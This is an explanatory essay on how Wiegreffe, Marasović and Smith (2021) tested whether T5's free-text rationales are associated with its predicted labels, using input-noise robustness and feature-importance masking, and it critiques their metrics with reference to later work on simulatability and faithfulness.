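# Measuring whether free-text rationales are associated with model labels: the tests of Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2021)

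## Models that give an answer and explain it

Researchers in natural language processing often train a language model to output an answer with a sentence or two explaining it. These explanations are usually fluent, and they can convince a reader even when they are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2021) proposed two tests for a connection between answer and explanation, and ran them on a kind of model widely used in 2020 and 2021. Researchers still ask similar questions about newer systems. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) scores explanations from image-reading models separately on whether they fit the image and whether they fit the model's decision.

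One of the 2021 examples is the multiple-choice question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The trained model outputs "have fun", which is correct, and then the explanation "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". A crowdworker explaining the same answer wrote "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Reading the model's explanation can't establish whether it has anything to do with how the model chose "have fun". The explanation agrees with the answer, but it would agree equally well if the model had picked "have fun" because of the friends, because of the word "trying", or because the phrase was common among correct answers in its training data.

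A model's answer to a task is its *label*, and an explanation of the label is a *rationale*. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, distinguishes rationales by form. An *extractive rationale* consists of words selected from the input. A *free-text rationale* is ordinary prose and can use words and facts that are not in the input. Some tasks need free-text rationales. An extractive rationale for the hamburger question could highlight "hamburger with friends", but it could not include the missing step, that people who eat together usually want a good time, because the question does not state it.

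Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have one without the other. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree because any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so someone will always find an input on which the two diverge.

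### The human explanations

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith trained the models on two collections of human-written rationales. One, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), adds rationales to an existing dataset of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to label whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing with a dark-haired woman standing behind, and the hypothesis calls them a young mother and her daughter. The label is neutral, and the rationale reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." The dataset has about 549,000 training examples.

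The hamburger question comes from CoS-E. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) built it on a set of commonsense questions and described it in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Version 1.0 has three answer choices per question and 7,610 training examples, while version 1.11 has five choices and 9,741 training examples.

CoS-E is much messier than E-SNLI. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers whether human-written rationales supported their labels, using 100 examples from each dataset and five raters per example. A majority of raters approved 78% of the E-SNLI rationales and 16% of those from the five-choice version of CoS-E. For one CoS-E question about what a little girl thought boys had, the answer was "cooties" and the rationale was "american horror comedy film directed". Wiegreffe and Marasović found the sentence "rivers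 flow trough valleys" attached to 529 different questions in v1.11, about one in twenty of the whole dataset, probably by a single annotator. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith also report results on v1.0 because they did not find such noise in that version.

In both datasets, annotators were given the correct label and explained it. A model trained on their explanations therefore learns to write what a person would write to defend the correct answer. The training does not reward an accurate description of the model's own computation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out more generally that training text generators on human explanations favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

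### Five versions of one model

All the models in the 2021 experiments start from T5-Base, which Google researchers had pretrained on large amounts of text. It has 220 million parameters, which is small by later standards. T5 treats every task as turning one text into another, so a label is a word or phrase that the model generates. Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned it in five ways on each dataset, always using correct labels and human rationales. In their notation, I is the input, R the rationale and O the output label.

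| Variant | Receives | Generates |
|---|---|---|
| I→R | the input | a rationale |
| R→O | a rationale (for CoS-E, also the answer choices) | a label |
| I→OR | the input | a label, then a rationale |
| IR→O | the input and a rationale | a label |
| I→O | the input | a label |

Both tests concern the *self-rationalizing model*, I→OR. It is trained with a method from Narang and colleagues, in which the input is prefixed with the word "explain" and the model learns to generate the label, then the marker "explanation:", then the rationale.

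T5 generates its output one piece at a time, each conditioned on the input and the output so far. Because the label comes before the rationale, the text of the rationale cannot have helped produce the label, though the label can influence the rationale. Rajani and colleagues reserve the word "reasoning" for systems that explain and then predict, and call the reverse order "rationalization". *Rationalization* (2017), an earlier paper on explaining the actions of artificial agents, uses the same word for explanations that resemble what a human would say and need not reflect the real decision process. An I→OR rationale could still be faithful, since the internal features that led the model to "have fun" could also shape the sentence that follows, but the output format does not guarantee that they do.

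### Why not explain first?

A *pipeline* instead reverses the order and makes the label depend on the rationale. It uses two separately trained models. I→R writes a rationale, and R→O picks a label from that rationale without access to the question.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, built a system of this kind for extractive rationales, called FRESH. One model scores the words of a document for importance, an extractor keeps a high-scoring snippet, and an independent classifier learns to label snippets without receiving the full documents. The rationale is called "faithful by construction" because the snippet is the only text that can have influenced the classifier's label, however complicated the classifier is. This holds even if the importance scores poorly reflect how the first model works, because the guarantee concerns only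 the final classifier.

The guarantee is also narrower than the name suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the selecting model can determine the label itself and pass on a snippet that signals it, for instance by taking words from the beginning of the text for one class and from the end for another. They call this a Trojan explanation. To test for such signals, they trained a classifier on the positions of the selected words, not the words themselves. It matched FRESH's labels 35% of the time on a four-way news classification task, where chance is 25%. For an older pipeline on film reviews, it matched 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the pipelines' own classifiers may not use this information, but nothing in the construction prevents it.

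Wiegreffe and colleagues raise a similar concern about free-text pipelines. They argue that a rationale should depend on the label it explains, so an I→R model has to predict a label implicitly before it can write a useful rationale. They imagine a corpus where the same sentences are annotated for several tasks. Without some indication of the task, I→R would write the same rationale for every task.

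But their main objections are empirical, and the first concerns accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for three arrangements on the E-SNLI test set and the CoS-E validation sets, which are used because CoS-E has no test rationales.

| Dataset | I→O, label only | I→OR, label then rationale | Pipeline, rationale then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 90.95 | 90.81 | 89.11 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.16 | 64.84 | 53.47 |
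| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.75 | 55.61 | 45.45 |

The pipeline has 440 million parameters, twice as many as I→OR, and does worse on every dataset. The gap is 1.70 points on E-SNLI and more than 10 points on both versions of CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller on E-SNLI because the dataset has hundreds of thousands of examples and only three labels, so I→R can learn which input features go with which label even though it isn't given the labels.

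Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith also fed rationales from both kinds of model to the same R→O model. On v1.11, it recovered the correct label from 53.15% of the I→OR rationales and 45.45% of the I→R rationales; on E-SNLI, the figures were 90.52% and 89.11%. The higher I→OR figures are weaker evidence of better explanations than they seem, because an I→OR rationale follows a label and often repeats it. For example, the rationale "Having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" explains almost nothing, but a model can recover the label by matching it against the three choices.

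The other objection is to *sufficiency*, the assumption that a rationale contains everything needed to choose the label. This assumption suits tasks in which the answer sits in a passage of the text. In the hamburger case, the annotator wrote "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" to complement the question, but R→O receives only that sentence and the three choices, without the question about what people are trying to do.

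To measure how much accuracy is lost when a model predicts from the rationale alone, Wiegreffe and colleagues gave human-written rationales to R→O and to IR→O, which also receives the input. Restoring the input raised accuracy by 1.05 points on E-SNLI (from 97.67 to 98.72), by 5.58 on CoS-E v1.0 (84.84 to 90.42) and by 12.21 on v1.11 (68.63 to 80.84). The v1.11 figure probably overstates the loss, since no model can recover an answer from an unrelated sentence about rivers and valleys. The v1.0 figure is less affected by this problem.

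E-SNLI does well because Camburu and colleagues, who collected it, asked annotators for self-contained rationales. Even so, they note that "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". (The 2021 paper misquotes the rationale as "A woman is not a person", so the example no longer works.) Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against making self-contained rationales a general standard, since a good explanation may well make sense only alongside what it explains.

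These numbers suggest that insufficiency accounts for the smaller part of the pipeline's poor performance. On CoS-E v1.0, R→O reaches 84.84% with human rationales and 53.47% with generated ones, a drop of 31 points, compared with 5.58 points from withholding the question. The comparison favors the human rationales because their writers knew the correct answer (58% of the v1.0 rationales contain it). Still, most of the loss seems to come from the first model, which has to write a useful rationale without being given the label.

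The evidence against pipelines is strong for two T5-Base models trained on CoS-E, but weaker for explaining first in general. In the experiments of Camburu and colleagues, which used older and smaller networks, going from label-first to rationale-first lowered accuracy by about two points but raised the share of correct explanations in a hand-checked sample from 35% to 64%. The order of the outputs does not account for the whole rise, because they had selected the label-first model for its accuracy and the better rationale-first model also had an attention mechanism. Rajani and colleagues generated a rationale first and then gave the classifier both the rationale and the question, which raised validation accuracy on CoS-E v1.0 from 63.8% to 72.6%. Their design avoids the sufficiency problem but no longer guarantees that the classifier uses the rationale, since it also has access to the question.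 A later pipeline, *PINTO* (2022), obtains its rationales by prompting a language model and trains the second model with an extra objective meant to make it rely on them. It outperformed its baselines in accuracy and scored higher on faithfulness.

### What the self-rationalizing model leaves open

I→OR needs one model where a pipeline needs two, and it loses less accuracy. It is still less accurate than I→O, which only outputs a label, by 0.14 points on E-SNLI, 4.32 on CoS-E v1.0 and 6.14 on v1.11. This loss must come from training the same parameters to both predict labels and write rationales, since the model outputs the label before it writes the rationale.

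Sharing parameters does not necessarily tie the explanation to the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large network with more parameters than either task requires could learn to predict labels and imitate human rationales equally well without using shared information for the two. Narang and colleagues had raised the same doubt about their own method, writing that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of accurately describing what caused its prediction. In that case, one computation would produce "have fun", and another would take that finished label and produce the sentence about having fun in the style of CoS-E.

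Wiegreffe and colleagues tested for *label-rationale association*, a connection inside the model between what produces the label and what produces the rationale. Association is necessary for faithfulness, because a rationale from an unrelated process could describe the model's reasons only by chance. It is not sufficient, because connected processes can still produce a misleading rationale. No method existed for assessing association in free-text rationales from a single model trained jointly to produce both, so they proposed two. *Robustness equivalence* compares how well the label and rationale hold up as noise in the input increases. *Feature importance agreement* compares which input words matter for each.

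## Adding noise to the input: do label and rationale fail together?

The robustness equivalence test adds increasing amounts of noise to the input and measures when the label and the rationale fail. If the same features inside the model produce both, they should fail at about the same noise level. If the rationale still makes sense after the label has become wrong, or stops making sense while the label is still correct, that would suggest that two separate processes produce them.

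It is harder to tell when a rationale has stopped being valid than when a label has changed, because many different sentences can explain the same answer. The model could replace "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" with "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" without making the explanation worse, so comparing the wording of two rationales doesn't show whether one has stopped being valid. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead measured how much the rationales help another model find the correct label.

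### The rationale quality score

Their measure, the *rationale quality score*, is the difference in accuracy between IR→O, which reads the input and a rationale, and I→O, which reads only the input:

rationale quality = acc(IR→O) − acc(I→O)

On CoS-E v1.0, I→O labels 69.16% of the questions correctly. IR→O reaches 90.42% with human rationales, so these rationales score 90.42 − 69.16 = +21.26. The rationales that the self-rationalizing model, I→OR, generates for the same questions score −6.21. This implies that IR→O labels 62.95% correctly with these rationales, which is worse than I→O does without any.

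A rationale can fit the model's label perfectly and still lower the score, because the score counts only correct labels. The negative score therefore doesn't have to mean that the rationales are badly written. I→OR chooses the correct label 64.84% of the time, which is close to 62.95%. This is probably because its rationales support whatever label it has chosen, and IR→O usually predicts the same label, even when it is wrong. Two similar averages can't prove that explanation.

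The room for improvement also differs between datasets. On E-SNLI, I→O is already 90.95% accurate, so no set of rationales could score above 9.05, and the human rationales score 7.77. A five-point drop would be large on E-SNLI but modest on CoS-E.

To check the score against human judgment, one author annotated "60 instances from both E-SNLI and CoS-E v1.11" and agreed with it 82.5% of the time. That probably means 60 from each dataset, since 82.5% of 120 is a whole number and 82.5% of 60 is not. The agreement is encouraging, but the only annotator was an author, and the sample leaves out CoS-E v1.0, which the paper uses for its main illustrations.

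### Turning up the noise

T5 converts each piece of the input text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. Wiegreffe and colleagues added Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ² to these numbers while the trained I→OR model was answering test questions. A larger σ² distorts the input more. At σ² = 20, a typical number shifts by about 4.5. The damage depends on the scale of T5's embeddings, so the same σ² could do much more or less damage in another model.

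At each noise level, the label and the rationale can each be stable or unstable, which gives four cases.

| | Rationale stable | Rationale unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Label stable** | fits an association | counts against one |
| **Label unstable** | counts against one | fits an association |

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the effect on labels by counting how many changed from the model's noise-free prediction and by tracking accuracy. They used the quality score to measure the effect on rationales. They added noise only to the input of I→OR. IR→O received the original question and the rationale I→OR generated from the noisy input.

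On CoS-E v1.0, label accuracy drops most between σ² = 15 and σ² = 20, and the rationale quality score reaches its minimum at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that label and rationale are both stable up to 15 and both unstable from 20 onwards. On v1.11, most label changes occur between 10 and 20, and the quality score also reaches its minimum at 20. On E-SNLI, most label changes occur between 15 and 30, and Wiegreffe and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They judge that the model passes the test on all three datasets.

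The hamburger question follows the same pattern:

| σ² | Label | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | have fun | the original sentence, that having fun is people's only aim |
| 10 | have fun | eating a hamburger with friends is fun |
| 20 | fragments of the question, mixed with T5's placeholder markers | a hamburger is a hamburger |
| 30 | none that can be separated from the rest | "a indigestion:" over and over |

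At σ² = 10, the rationale differs from the original but is still valid, and arguably better. By σ² = 20, both the label and the rationale have failed.

As the output gets worse, the quality score falls to a minimum and then rises again. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that IR→O stops using rationales once they are bad enough and then behaves much like I→O, which would bring the difference between the two back towards zero. In the hamburger example, the output at σ² = 30 still points IR→O towards a wrong answer, "indigestion". At σ² = 35 the model produces little except quotation marks, which don't suggest any answer. The researchers therefore treat every rationale beyond the minimum as unstable, even where the score has recovered.

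This is a sensible way to read the curve, but the scale is odd. If IR→O ignored a rationale and answered as I→O would, that rationale would score 0. The model's undisturbed rationales on CoS-E v1.0 score −6.21. Pure noise can therefore score higher than a fluent explanation, and the score alone does not show which of the two produced it.

Under heavy noise, the label accuracy of I→OR falls to 0, below the one-third expected from guessing among three choices. This happens because heavy noise can make I→OR omit the marker "explanation:". Without the marker, there is no reliable way to tell where the label ends, and the output often mentions several answer choices. Wiegreffe and colleagues count the label as wrong in these cases.

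That rule can count a correct answer as wrong because of its formatting. For a CoS-E question about what to do when communicating with a boss, the correct choice is "transfer of information". At σ² = 20 the model's output still begins with "transfer of information:", but it lacks the word "explanation", so the label counts as wrong. Some of the steep fall between 15 and 20 may come from formatting failures like this one. The paper does not break down the errors, so it is hard to say how much.

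### Does failing together show a connection?

The test is better at finding a missing connection than at establishing one. If a model had learned to write the same vague sentence for every question, like the CoS-E annotator with the rivers and valleys, noise would change its labels but not its rationales, and the test would reveal this. The test usefully shows that T5 does not behave that way. But the fact that both fail at similar noise levels is much weaker support for the conclusion that "the model demonstrates high label-rationale association".

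One problem is that the curves are averages over a whole dataset. If half of the labels and half of the rationales fail at some noise level, they could belong to the same questions or to entirely different ones, and the curves would look the same. Counting how many questions fall into each of the four cases would distinguish these possibilities, but the published results don't include such a count.

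Wiegreffe and colleagues also compare the curves by eye, looking for the region where each one is steepest. They set no threshold for how far apart two drops can be before the model fails. In an earlier version of the paper, they instead scored rationales by whether the R→O model could recover the correct label from the rationale alone. On CoS-E v1.0, that measure fell between σ² = 5 and 20, while the labels changed between 10 and 20. Taken literally, this means that rationales got worse between 5 and 10 while labels did not, which is one of the cases that count against an association. They treated it as a slight exception and passed the model. That may well be right, but without a threshold, a reader can't tell what result would have made them fail it.

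The quality score can fall for two different reasons, and the average mixes them. Another CoS-E question asks where a man who wants air conditioning while watching a game will probably install it. Without noise, the model correctly answers "house", with the rationale that a house is the only place that would have air conditioning. At σ² = 20, the label changes to "movie theatre" and the rationale becomes "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie", followed by a few stray numbers. This is a very poor explanation but fairly good evidence of a connection, since the rationale changed with the label. The quality score doesn't reflect that connection, because a rationale for "movie theatre" steers IR→O away from the correct answer and so lowers the score. The score can also fall because the rationale has disintegrated, as with "A hamburger is a hamburger".

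Even the air conditioning example can be explained without shared reasoning. I→OR writes its label first, so it can copy "movie theatre" into the rationale that follows.

Label and rationale can also both be stable while having little to do with each other. Asked what using a computer to talk to a granddaughter might cause, the model answers "stress" (the correct answer is "happiness"). Its rationale is "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter", which gives no reason to expect stress. The label stays the same up to σ² = 15, and the rationale changes only slightly, to "a computer is used to talk to people". A stable label with a stable rationale is a good result on this test, even though this rationale never supported the label.

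The most serious gap is the lack of a control. The label and rationale both depend on the same noisy input, so once the noise makes a question unreadable, any model that needs the question will fail. Suppose one copy of T5 were trained to write labels and a separate copy to write rationales. Both might well fail at about the same noise level, because they start from the same pretrained weights and read the same damaged embeddings, and they would then pass the test despite having no connection to each other.

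This objection concerns the test's design and doesn't show that unconnected models would pass. Wiegreffe and colleagues already had suitable models for checking this, I→O and I→R, but did not add the same noise to both and draw the same curves. That comparison would have shown how much agreement to expect between unconnected models. If the separate models had failed at clearly different noise levels, the result for I→OR would be much more impressive. Without that baseline, robustness equivalence mostly rules out gross mismatches.

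### Predicting the right label or the model's label

The 2021 paper mistakenly called its rationale quality score *simulatability*. Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right, while the rationale quality score measures how much it helps an observer find the correct answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues corrected the error in the 2022 version and thanked Aaron Chan, a researcher at the University of Southern California, for pointing it out.

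Simulatability and the quality score diverge whenever the model is wrong, which happens more often as noise is added. If I→OR wrongly predicts "movie theatre" and generates a rationale supporting it, an observer who reads the rationale should find it easier to guess that prediction, so simulatability would go up even as the quality score went down. Simulatability seems the more natural choice for testing whether label and rationale are connected, at least until the noise is so heavy that the model no longer produces a recognizable label.

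Researchers still measure simulatability by a subtraction like the one in the 2021 paper. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains one observer model with explanations and one without, and compares how accurately they predict the original model's outputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses human observers as well as language models. In both studies, the observers try to predict the model's behavior, including its errors.

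### Testing the score itself

In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) went on to study how reliable scores of this kind are. They needed rationales that they already knew should score well, so they used the model's predicted label as its own rationale. If the model answers "have fun", the rationale is also "have fun". No rationale can be more consistent with a label than the label itself, so a score that measures consistency should rate it very highly.

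Chan and colleagues tested four scores, including one modeled on the 2021 rationale quality score. Both versions use two pretrained T5 models as observers and train them to predict the correct labels. The newer version counts how often the observers match the task model's own label, so its numbers do not carry over exactly to the original. Chan and colleagues proposed an alternative whose observers start from random weights and learn to predict the task model's labels. Each cell of the table gives the 2021-style score first and the alternative second.

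| Dataset | Score when the rationale is the model's own label | Gap between correctly and wrongly answered items | Change when a different label replaces the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | −1.70 / 54.77 | 20.18 / 1.85 | 40.53 / 40.83 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 17.93 / 23.83 | 27.56 / 5.37 | 83.09 / 26.21 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 21.16 / 23.48 | 22.61 / 6.28 | 84.14 / 25.55 |

The E-SNLI result looks bad for the 2021-style score, because telling the observer exactly what the model answered made its predictions slightly worse on average, though the result varied a lot between the three training runs (standard deviation 8.25). The gap between this result and 54.77 is partly due to the 2021-style score having less room to rise. Each score is a difference between two accuracies, so 54.77 is possible only if the observer was right at most about 45% of the time without a rationale. A pretrained T5 does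 far better than that on E-SNLI, so a rationale can add little. Chan and colleagues regard this as the flaw, because what the observer learned in pretraining hides what the rationale contributes. The two scores are much closer on CoS-E, which is a harder task.

The score gap between correctly and wrongly answered items matters more for the noise test. A label used as its own rationale is equally consistent whether the label is right or wrong, so the gap should be near zero, but for the 2021-style score it is 20 to 28 points. Noise turns right answers into wrong ones, so a score with such a gap could change because the model is making more mistakes, even if each rationale still matched its label.

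The last column favors the original design. Here Chan and colleagues randomly swapped the model's label for another one, which completely changes the meaning of the "rationale", so a large change in the score is good. The 2021-style score changed far more than the alternative on both versions of CoS-E and about as much on E-SNLI. It also changed little when they reworded the rationale without altering its meaning, and they rate it the best overall on this part of the evaluation. The noise test depends on detecting a loss of meaning, although a swap between two clear labels is easier to detect than a sentence's gradual loss of meaning.

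Chan and colleagues acknowledge that using the label as the ideal rationale has a drawback, because the label gets the highest score but explains almost nothing about how the model reached its answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had already proposed a version of simulatability that controls for explanations that directly give away the model's output. The rationale quality score has no such control, so a rationale that only repeats a correct answer can score as well as one that explains it.

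These scores have the same problem with much larger observers. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a classifier's outputs after reading explanations of its earlier predictions. Observers that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct answer would have scored 0.5. Explanations usually changed the predictions only a little. Poché and colleagues suspect that the observers mostly solve the task themselves, much as IR→O may do when its rationale becomes gibberish, but they don't claim that the explanations go unused.

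They then replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that observers would have to learn from the explanations. The highest-scoring explanation simply named the hidden class. Chan and colleagues would want a consistency score to rate such an explanation highly, while Poché and colleagues count it as a failure of the evaluation. For robustness equivalence, there is a case for counting repetition, since a rationale that copies the label is trivially connected to it, but that connection is a poor guide to whether the rationale explains anything.

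A newer kind of test avoids much of this problem. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), an observer sees the original question and the model's answer, then predicts the same model's answer to a modified question, once without the explanation and once with it. Because the observer knows the original answer both times, an explanation that merely repeats it gives no new information.

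## Comparing which input words matter for the label and for the rationale

Feature importance agreement looks at individual words, whereas the noise test distorts the whole input at once. If the word "friends" helped the model choose the label "have fun", it should also have helped the model write the rationale for that choice, and vice versa. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this in several ways between October 2020 and August 2022. On the first measure, the label and the rationale seemed to depend on different words, but the model passed on the last measure.

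### Scoring each input word

T5 gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, the *logit*, and outputs the token with the highest one. *Gradient attribution* measures how strongly that logit responds to a very small change in the embedding of one input word. The calculation gives one derivative for each number in the embedding, and some rule has to reduce these to a single score:

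a(i, k) = f(∇ᵢ ℓₖ)

Here ℓₖ is the logit of the k-th output token, ∇ᵢ ℓₖ is the list of its derivatives with respect to the embedding of input word i, and f is the rule that reduces this list to one number. The rule can be the sum of the derivatives or their L1 norm, which is the sum of their absolute values. If an embedding had only two numbers, with derivatives 0.3 and −0.5, the plain sum would be −0.2 and the L1 norm 0.8. Positive and negative derivatives cancel in a plain sum, so a word with a lot of influence can get a score near zero.

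The output has many tokens, so Wiegreffe and colleagues add up the scores of each input word over all of them. The total splits into a label part and a rationale part:

a(i) = Σ a(i, k) over label tokens + Σ a(i, k) over rationale tokens = L(i) + R(i)

In this invented example, the model outputs the label "fun" and the two-word rationale "friends relax":

| Input word | "fun" | "friends" | "relax" | Label score L | Rationale score R |
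|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hamburger | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| friends | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| trying | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

"Friends" matters most for both the label and the rationale, but "hamburger" and "trying" swap ranks. The rationale scores are larger only because the rationale has more tokens, so a comparison has to use proportions or ranks.

For the real hamburger question, the label scores are high for the words "have fun", one of the answer choices in the input. The rationale scores are spread more evenly, with peaks on the main nouns and on verbs such as "trying".

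T5 outputs the label before the rationale. A different input word might have changed the label and therefore the rationale, but the gradient treats the label as fixed, so the rationale scores do not count this effect. If the model builds its rationale mostly by copying the label, its rationale scores could look unrelated to its label scores even though the rationale depends entirely on the label.

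### Similar scores, scrambled ranks

In the October 2020 version, Wiegreffe and colleagues used the plain sum and compared the two lists of scores directly. *Cosine similarity* compares their proportions, and is 1 if the proportions are identical. *Kendall's τ* compares only the order, by checking for every pair of words whether both lists rank the same word higher. It runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed), and 0 means no relationship.

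On CoS-E v1.0, the cosine was about 0.25, or 0.6 with absolute values, and τ was near 0. On average, the five most important words for the label and the five most important for the rationale had no word in common. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that the overlap was low.

The cosine of 0.6 is weak evidence that the two lists of scores are related. Two unrelated lists of normally distributed scores would have a cosine of about 0.64 after taking absolute values, because vectors with only positive entries tend to point in similar directions. The shared-word count is no better than chance either, since two random lists of five words from a 25-word input would share one word on average.

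In March 2021 they switched to the L1 norm, and the cosines rose to 0.89, 0.83 and 0.84 on the three datasets. But τ stayed at 0.03, 0.06 and −0.01. They explained that the scores within each list were nearly uniform, so any two lists have a high cosine, while tiny differences between words are enough to change their ranks.

For example, if five words have label scores of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 and rationale scores of 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10, the cosine is 0.97 even though the order is reversed and τ is −1. The cosine can also be high when the scores vary more. Two unrelated lists of positive scores have a cosine of about 0.84 if the standard deviation in each list is 44% of the mean. The high cosines from March 2021 are therefore very weak evidence that the same words matter for both outputs.

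It's harder to say how much weight the near-zero τ deserves. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022), which compares attribution methods, also found that small differences in scores lower τ sharply, and recommends Pearson's correlation instead. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), which compares attributions for answers and explanations in newer models, prefers rank correlation, because its cosine values fell in a narrow range and rank correlation separated good explanations from bad ones more clearly. Pearson's correlation would at least have avoided the problem with uniform scores, because it subtracts each list's average. For the five invented words it is −1, the same as τ.

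A low τ also doesn't rule out agreement about the few words that matter most, because τ gives every pair of words equal weight. If most words in a question hardly matter, they make up most of the pairs, and their order is mostly noise.

### Masking the important words and retraining

Wiegreffe and colleagues then switched to ROAR (remove and retrain), which Sara Hooker and colleagues had developed in 2019 for image classifiers. The final version of their paper reports only this form of the test. They preferred it because it tests sets of words together and shows whether words important for the label matter for the rationale, or the other way around.

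The procedure has four steps:

1. Score the words of every training and test input with the trained I→OR model, using either the label scores or the rationale scores.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10% of tokens in each input with the mask tokens T5 saw in pretraining.
3. Train a new model on the masked training set and evaluate it on the masked test set.
4. Repeat with 20% and 30%, and compare each result with that of a model trained on inputs with the same share of randomly chosen tokens masked.

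Retraining is necessary because a model that has never seen masked inputs might fail on them only because they are unfamiliar. If the retrained model still does worse than one trained on inputs with random words masked, the masked words must have carried useful information. According to the paper, inputs average about 14 tokens in CoS-E v1.0 and 20 in E-SNLI, so masking 10% removes only one or two tokens.

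Before testing whether the label and rationale scores agreed, Wiegreffe and colleagues checked each set of scores against its own output. Masking the words with high label scores lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, and masking the words with high rationale scores lowered the rationale quality score more than random masking did. They also used the label check on CoS-E v1.0 to choose the reducing rule, and masking by L1 norm scores lowered accuracy more than masking by plain sum scores. This is a good reason to distrust the October 2020 numbers, which came from the plain sum.

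The agreement test then masks the words that matter for the label and measures rationale quality, and masks the words that matter for the rationale and measures label accuracy. The paper shows the results as curves, and the table gives their direction.

| Words masked | Label accuracy | Rationale quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest label scores | below random masking on CoS-E v1.0 (own output) | worse than random masking on all three datasets |
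| Highest rationale scores | below random masking on CoS-E v1.0, by less than with label scores | worse than random masking on all three datasets (own output) |

The model passes if "at least one of these values is notably different from random", so agreement in one direction is enough. Wiegreffe and colleagues do not define "notably". They conclude that the model shows label-rationale association on all three datasets.

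### Reading the rationale curve in two directions

On CoS-E v1.0, the rationale quality score falls to a turning point and then rises again as more words are masked, as it did with increasing noise. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore use two criteria: masking important words should give a *lower* score than random masking before either curve reaches its turning point, and a *higher* score after both curves have passed theirs.

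Suppose that at 30% masking the score is −7 for important words and −9 for random words. Normally, this would mean that random masking did more damage. But if both curves have passed their turning points, the same scores count as evidence that masking the important words did more damage. This reasoning is plausible, but the researchers have to locate the turning points on the same curves they are trying to interpret, with only three levels of masking. The criteria also don't cover cases where one curve has turned and the other has not.

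This score has a more basic problem as a test of whether label words matter for the rationale. Masking the words that matter for the label makes more labels wrong, and rationales for wrong labels lower the score, as in the "movie theatre" example. The score would therefore fall even if the masked words had no direct influence on the rationale. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith concede in the appendix that a low score can come from poor label prediction rather than poor rationales, but they do not apply this point to the agreement test. Such a fall shows that the rationale follows the label, but not that the two rely on the same input words, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

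The other direction, which tests whether the input words that matter for the rationale also affect label accuracy, is therefore better evidence. Label accuracy has no turning point to interpret, and because the model outputs the label before the rationale, a bad rationale cannot have made the label wrong.

### Is random masking a fair comparison?

Even in this direction, random masking is an easy baseline to beat. In "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", a random mask will often hide "a", "with" or "to" and leave the question understandable. Any method that tends to choose "hamburger", "friends" and "eating" will do more damage, whichever output it is meant to explain, because almost any task based on this question needs those words.

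Research on images shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of hiding 30% of a bird photograph at random. The retrained classifier had 73% accuracy when scattered pixels were hidden and 44% when a single rectangle was hidden. Neither method uses any information about the model, but the rectangle would look like an excellent attribution method if the scattered pixels were the baseline. They also found that blurring attribution maps, which cannot add information about the model, improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Text has no direct equivalent of a blurred image, but the choice of baseline seems to matter there too. A stricter version of the 2021 test would compare important words with randomly chosen *content* words.

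One of the paper's results makes this concern much stronger. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared raw gradients with a variant that multiplies each gradient by the embedding itself. On CoS-E v1.0, the two methods lowered label accuracy by similar amounts but mostly chose different words. The two methods shared 17% of the tokens in their top 10%, 24% in their top 20% and 31% in their top 30%. Two random selections of those sizes would share 10%, 20% and 30% on average.

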